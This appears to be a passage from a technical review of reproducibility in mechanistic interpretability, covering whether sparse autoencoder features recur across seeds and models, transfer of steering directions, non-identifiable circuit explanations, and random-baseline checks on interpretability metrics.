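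Despite this match, an SAE trained on one model fails on another. McCann measured explained variance, which is negative when an SAE does worse than always predicting the average activation. On other Pythia models, average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative from the third layer on. After McCann applied the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's, the same SAE explained 0.85 to 0.99 of the variance.

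We would expect the failure and recovery if the two models use different coordinates for similar information, as Li and Ni's image classifiers do. The high decoder match is much harder to explain. An SAE reads and writes in the same space, so if the two models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, their decoder directions should too. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the best match between randomly rotated dictionaries should be about 0.18, but the observed match is 0.91. McCann's explanation, that the decoders align while the encoder reads from a rotated frame, doesn't resolve this conflict.

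A shared starting point would explain this agreement if training barely turned the features away from it. An average cosine of 0.91 would require each feature to turn by only about 17 degrees. McCann doesn't state the SAEs' starting weights, but the Pythia SAEs were trained on only 256 texts of 256 tokens, or about 65,000 activations, whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens. These dictionaries from different models also agree more closely than independently started dictionaries from one model usually do, which is suspicious. Checking whether matched features have the same index in each dictionary would test for a shared start.

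The recovery after rotation is also weaker evidence about features than it seems. In the tiny model, the SAE explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance of random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for rotated activations from another seed. Good reconstruction therefore mainly shows that the rotation lined up the directions in which the activations vary most.

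A more direct test is whether each feature fires on the same tokens in both models. On Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's strengths in the two models was at most 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. After rotation, 15% to 51% of features, depending on the layer, had a correlation above 0.5. Rotation therefore recovers much, but far from all, of what individual features do.

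McCann also claims that the rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. One piece of evidence is their distance from the identity matrix $I$ (no rotation), which follows

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\text{tr}(R),$$

where $\text{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $R$. With $d = 512$, the distance is 32 whenever this sum is zero, and McCann measured 31.99. But a simple renumbering of the neurons that leaves none in its old place also gives exactly 32. The other main test compares the rotations' eigenvalues with those of random rotations, and moving every neuron along by one position would pass that test almost perfectly. McCann did separately rule out that the rotations are close to a renumbering. Together, the tests show that the models' coordinates have little in common, but not that every possible rotation is equally likely.

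Coordinates also drift within one training run. An SAE trained on Pythia-70M after 3,000 steps had an explained variance of −0.86 on the same model after 143,000 steps. Rotation raised it to 0.73. This result comes from a single pair of checkpoints at one layer. McCann also notes in a blog post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, that nobody has tested the rotation explanation on models with 10 billion parameters or more.

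### What several models can show

Rerunning a tool on one model tests how consistent the tool is. If a direction or circuit arose by chance in that model's training, a reliable tool will find it every time, even if another model lacks it. A claim about what a training recipe produces, or about language models in general, has to be tested on more than one trained model.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested such a claim with 11 models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. These models have activations of different lengths, so a rotation can't connect them. Instead, the researchers ran the same unlabelled prompts through two models and fitted a linear map from the activations of one to those of the other. They then carried a refusal direction through the map and measured how much of the effect of the second model's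 own refusal direction it reproduced:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E_{carried} - E_0}{E_{own} - E_0}.$$

Here $E$ is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses under steering, and $E_0$ is the share without steering.

A map fitted on ordinary questions gave an average recovery of 54%, while random directions gave at most 1%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's data raised recovery to 102%. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems gave 2%. So a failed transfer between two models may mean only that the map's data didn't cover the relevant kind of text.

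The 54% result is better evidence of a shared direction than the 102% result, because the data for the 54% map contained no prompts chosen for being harmful. The prompts added for the 102% map let it learn how the second model represents harmful requests. Armstrong and colleagues found that these same 32 prompts are enough to build a refusal direction directly in the second model, with 97% recovery.

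A direction that separates correct from incorrect answers is a stronger test. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the direction carried over from the first model recovered 88% of the accuracy gain that the second model's own direction gave. The main direction of variation in the second model's unlabelled activations did worse than the model's ordinary answers. The labels from the first model therefore added information that this simple method couldn't extract from the second model alone. Armstrong and colleagues tested only single directions, so we don't yet know whether SAE features and circuits carry over as well.

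## Whether a finding that fails to replicate is evidence about the model

One SAE may contain a feature for abbreviated country names in court citations while a second SAE, trained on the same activations from a different random start, contains nothing like it. Paulo and Belrose found a case of this kind. The second SAE may have missed something real, or the feature may be an accident of the first SAE's random start. The two SAEs may also be different but equally good descriptions of the same activations. How much the mismatch matters depends on what the researcher claimed about the feature.

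### Four claims about a feature

Researchers use dictionaries to support at least four kinds of claim:

- an effect claim, that adding or removing this direction changes the model's output in a certain way
- a unit claim, that the feature is one of the variables the model itself computes with
- a completeness claim, that the dictionary contains all of the model's features at this layer
- an absence claim, that the model has no feature for some concept because the dictionary has none

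A failed replication barely weakens the claim that adding a direction changes the model's behavior. The researcher still has the original direction and can add it to the model's activations again. Finding that the same direction stopped working on new prompts would be stronger evidence against the claim, but training a second SAE doesn't test that.

A mismatch between dictionaries does weaken the claim that the feature is a unit of the model's computation. If the model computes with a fixed set of features and SAEs reliably find them, both dictionaries should contain this one. The mismatch means at least one of these assumptions is wrong, possibly only the one about SAEs. Barez and colleagues leave open whether a "true" set of features exists.

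The failure to replicate most weakens the claim that a dictionary is complete. If the court-citation feature is real, its absence from the second dictionary is enough to show that the second dictionary is incomplete.

A claim that a model lacks something rests entirely on a failure to find it, so its strength depends on how much the method usually misses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how much sparse autoencoders miss on artificial data with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and target sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

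Suppose a concept has a 50% chance of being a real feature, and a dictionary would contain it 8% of the time if it were real and never if it were not. Not finding it in one dictionary lowers the probability that it is real only to 48%. Further runs may not help much, because the SAEs found mostly the common features and would probably miss the same rare ones again.

### How much a failure weighs

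Bayes' rule gives the effect of a failed replication on the unit claim. Let $r$ be the probability that a new run finds a real feature again, and $s$ the probability that it finds a match for a spurious one. Each failure multiplies the odds that the feature is real by

$$\frac{1-r}{1-s}.$$

Nobody has a list of a language model's real features, so nobody knows how often they recur across runs. The example below uses illustrative rates and assumes a 50% prior probability that the feature is real.

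| Real features recur in | Spurious features recur in | Probability of "real" after one failure | After three failures | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of runs | 5% of runs | 21% | 2% | 94% |
| 25% of runs | 5% of runs | 44% | 33% | 83% |

Three failures to replicate nearly rule the feature out with the more reliable method, but leave a one-in-three chance that it is real with the less reliable one. A failure is stronger evidence against a feature when the method is more likely to find real features again. A success is strong evidence for the feature with either method, because spurious features seldom recur.

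The figures for three failures assume that every real feature has the same chance of recurring in each run. The 96 GPT-2 dictionaries suggest otherwise, since many features recur in nearly every run and others in almost none. Suppose that 75% of real features always recur and the other 25% never do. The average is still 75%, and one failure still lowers the probability to 21%. But any real feature that fails once will now fail every time, so further failures are no evidence against it. After three failures the probability is

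$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.95^3} = 0.23,$$

instead of 2%. More runs of the same method can't settle the question in this case, but a different method might.

### Different explanations that pass the same tests

The Bayesian example also assumes that a feature is either real or spurious. That division may be wrong if several incompatible explanations fit the model equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

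Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this:

$$(x \text{ OR } y) \text{ AND NOT } (x \text{ AND } y)$$

$$(x \text{ AND NOT } y) \text{ OR } (y \text{ AND NOT } x)$$

The two formulas always give the same output, but their intermediate steps can differ. When both inputs are 1, the two bracketed terms are both 1 in the first formula and both 0 in the second. A researcher who wants to know how the network computes XOR has to find out which steps it uses.

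The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tried its possible circuits and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate so that the gates' values always fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They tested each candidate location with an interchange intervention, one of the stricter causal tests in the field, which replaces the activations there with those from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 locations that passed perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

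The network, the inputs and the tests stayed the same, so none of this is noise. A method that picked one of the 45,543 interpretations at random would almost never pick the same one twice, yet every interpretation it picked would pass the tests.

The totals overstate the number of substantially different explanations, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. XOR also has only four inputs, which constrain an explanation much less than ordinary text would. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one.

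They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits, each of which forms a working circuit for the whole network when joined to the unchanged earlier layers. Nobody can search a language model this way, so we don't know how many explanations would work for one.

### What more data can fix

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a scanner, and a standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to social emotions. The error came from running many tests without correcting for their number. The paper separates this kind of error from three others that also affect interpretability:

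| Problem | What goes wrong | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the seed, sample or settings, or comes from an uncorrected search | More data, repeated runs, corrections for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A different kind of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | New kinds of experiment, or a narrower set of permitted explanations |
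| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another, such as taking a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model uses the information | A different measurement or a weaker claim |

A small example in the paper shows why more data can't resolve non-identifiability. A model receives an input of 0 or 1, copies it to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Setting either node alone to zero doesn't change the output, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the model's output on every input. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves {A} and {B} tied.

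A new kind of experiment settles which circuit is correct. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1. The circuit {B} doesn't include A, so it predicts 0, which is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. This experiment is easy to choose because the two paths are known in advance. In a large network, finding interventions that distinguish redundant paths is an unsolved problem.

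A discovery method that picked {A} or {B} at random would return the same circuit in half of all pairs of runs, no matter how many inputs it used. The cosine between two difference-of-means steering vectors, however, approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. Researchers can therefore look for non-identifiability by increasing the sample and checking whether agreement keeps rising or levels off below 1.

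For SAEs, levelling off is ambiguous because training may have got stuck. If one run ends with a clearly lower loss, the other has not reached the best solution. Even with equal losses, both runs could be equally far from it.

### Whether to require reproducibility

Song and colleagues make the strongest case for treating reproducibility as a requirement. Many researchers hope to find canonical features, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further. A unique set has to be the same in every successful run, so consistency is a precondition for finding canonical features. Consistency also has practical uses. Labelling features takes a lot of work, and researchers can reuse the labels only if they can find the same features in the next dictionary. When a company trains an SAE on private data, outsiders can't check its features against the data, and recurrence across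 seeds is one of the few signs that a feature isn't an accident of one run.

The opposing view is that a dictionary only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is convenient. By the same reasoning, a feature that helps an engineer detect or prevent a behaviour is worth having, even if another SAE would divide the activations differently.

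Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that a tool useful on the tested prompts may fail on others. Explanations that agree on one set of prompts can disagree on another, and a researcher who doesn't know which explanation is right can't predict where the tool will fail. That is a good reason to test a tool under the conditions where people will use it, but it doesn't show that a tool has to be unique to be useful.

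A third option is to report all the candidates that the evidence can't tell apart, a set statisticians call an equivalence class. In the two-node example, the correct report before the extra experiment is that either node is enough. For an SAE, the report might name a subspace that recurs across seeds instead of a single direction, as with Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features. *From Plato to Aristotle* predicts that the starting weights and the regularization will largely decide whether runs agree on single directions in such subspaces, but will have less effect on whether they agree on the subspaces themselves.

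Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks need different amounts of agreement. A linear classifier works in any coordinates that preserve linear separation. Steering may need only the right subspace, while editing one piece of knowledge needs the individual feature. Nobody has yet tested these proposals systematically. If they are right, a direction that doesn't recur across runs, even though the subspace containing it does, is a problem for editing but perhaps not for steering. An equivalence class can also be too broad to be useful. For example, a subspace that fills most of the activation space gives little information about any one concept.

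An effect claim doesn't need reproducibility, but a unit claim is hard to defend without it, because a variable that the model uses can't depend on the seed used to train an SAE.

### Repeatable errors

It would be convenient if the converse held and agreement between runs showed that a finding was true. But runs can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose the result of run $i$ is

$$\hat\theta_i = \theta + b + e_i,$$

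where $\theta$ is the truth, $b$ is an error that all runs share and $e_i$ is an error specific to the run. The difference between two runs is $e_i - e_j$, and $b$ cancels out. A carpenter whose tape measure is missing its first centimetre will get nearly the same wrong length every time.

Shared errors can come from the texts, the loss, the type of SAE or a common starting dictionary. In the Bayesian example, a match was strong evidence that a feature was real because spurious features recurred in only 5% of runs. If a shared bias raised that rate to 75%, the same as for real features, a match would no longer help distinguish real features from spurious ones.

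One way to look for shared errors is to apply the method where there is little or nothing to find. Korznikov and colleagues did this by fixing parts of an SAE at random values. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the rest of the SAE learns. A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what each feature responds to. A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

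| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | RAVEL disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic explanations of the soft-frozen features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, so good scores on the usual metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general.

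"Match" is too strong for some of these results. No single baseline comes close on every score, and the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder is also far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can be written as

$$0.8\,u + 0.6\,v,$$

where $u$ is the random start and $v$ is any perpendicular direction that training chooses. It can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned feature, while the best match among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would be about 0.1. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves at most 0.31 for the learned part, probing fell to 0.64 and RAVEL to 0.68. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test, and its 0.69 on probing is good evidence that a high probing score doesn't require learned directions.

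Comparing independently initialized runs would expose a frozen decoder, because its random directions would match only at chance level. If the runs shared an initialization, however, those directions would match perfectly.

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They either drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones or used the model's weights from before training. Explanation scores were similar for trained and random models, although the gap was wider in small models than in the largest, which has 6.9 billion parameters.

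The features themselves did differ. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the randomized models most stayed tied to one or a few. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, and an SAE can recover it. A feature that encodes this information could recur in every run without reflecting anything the model learned. Agreement between runs is a better check than explanation scores, since far fewer features were stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' untrained GPT-2, but it can't show where a recurring feature comes from.

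Probes have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to detect favourable film reviews from each layer of BERT, an older Google language model, and of 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. New samples of reviews would probably give the same above-chance accuracy, because much of the information is already in the words. Twenty random copies are enough for the comparison to reach a p-value below 0.05.

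### A causal test of a finding from one run

If a feature appears in only one dictionary, a causal test can still support the claim that it has an effect. The researcher has to choose the feature and predict its effect first, then test it on prompts that played no part in the choice. Testing every feature and picking the best result could mislead, because in a dictionary of 16,384 features with no effect, about 819 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance.

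The effect also has to be larger than that of a suitable control, such as random directions of the same length or other features that fire equally often. Without a control, the researcher can't tell whether this direction matters or whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The new prompts should cover the situations where the claim is supposed to hold.

If the feature passes, its absence from later dictionaries doesn't invalidate the result. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes a similar view of its method for decomposing a model's weights. It describes convergence across seeds as "suggestive" that the method has found the right objects, but says faithfulness to the model's mechanisms is probably closer to the real goal.

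A causal test doesn't establish the unit claim. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, if adding a direction makes the model refuse, the direction can control refusal on the tested prompts, but the model may not normally use it to decide whether to refuse. The added vector may mix several concepts or work through a path that is usually inactive. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence, though that estimate depends on how one understands verbs such as "encodes".

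A negative causal result can also be misleading, because a redundant path may compensate for the one removed. In the two-node model, only removing both nodes would reveal their role.

### From one model to retrained models

Everything so far concerns a single trained model. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, points out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether it would exist in a larger GPT-2 or in one trained with another seed. If researchers find a mechanism in all $k$ models that they examine from one training recipe, they can say with 95% confidence that the share of the recipe's models that have it is at least

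$$0.05^{1/k}.$$

If every model tested shows a finding, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of training runs that would show it is 5% with one model, 72% with nine and 95% with 59. The bound assumes that the models are a random sample of runs from one training recipe, and it doesn't cover other architectures or training data.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same mechanism in another model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five kinds of correspondence. Two mechanisms can have the same function, sit in the same place, form at the same point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight or activation space.

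Trott tested two of these on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Trott looked for heads that attend mainly to the previous token, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models. The heads formed at nearly the same time, after about 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens). Their positions varied much more. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

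The average correlation of 0.99 between the growth curves of different seeds slightly overstates their agreement on timing, because any two curves that rise once from near zero at about the same time will be strongly correlated. Trott also identified the heads by where they attend and didn't test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how the smallest Pythia model, trained from different random seeds, learns to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. Performance developed in almost the same way in every seed, but the most important attention heads were in different layers. A claim that a particular layer handles ambiguous words would fail to replicate, but a claim that the model develops heads for this purpose could still hold.

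Two networks can run the same algorithm with components in different positions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks with 2 to 6 layers and 32 to 2,048 numbers per activation to carry out the same known program. These networks share an interpretation by design, although their components can't correspond one to one. Models trained in the ordinary way may not share an algorithm, so researchers have to test whether they do.

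Looser standards for a match also make chance matches more likely. *From Plato to Aristotle* describes how an earlier study of GPT-2 neurons corrected for this. The study took each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another seed and subtracted a chance level, estimated from the neuron's highest correlation with randomly rotated neurons from that seed.

If a mechanism is missing from a retrained model, the finding in the original model still stands. Its absence is evidence against the broader claim that the training recipe produces this mechanism, but only to the extent that the search could have recognized it in a different position or set of coordinates.
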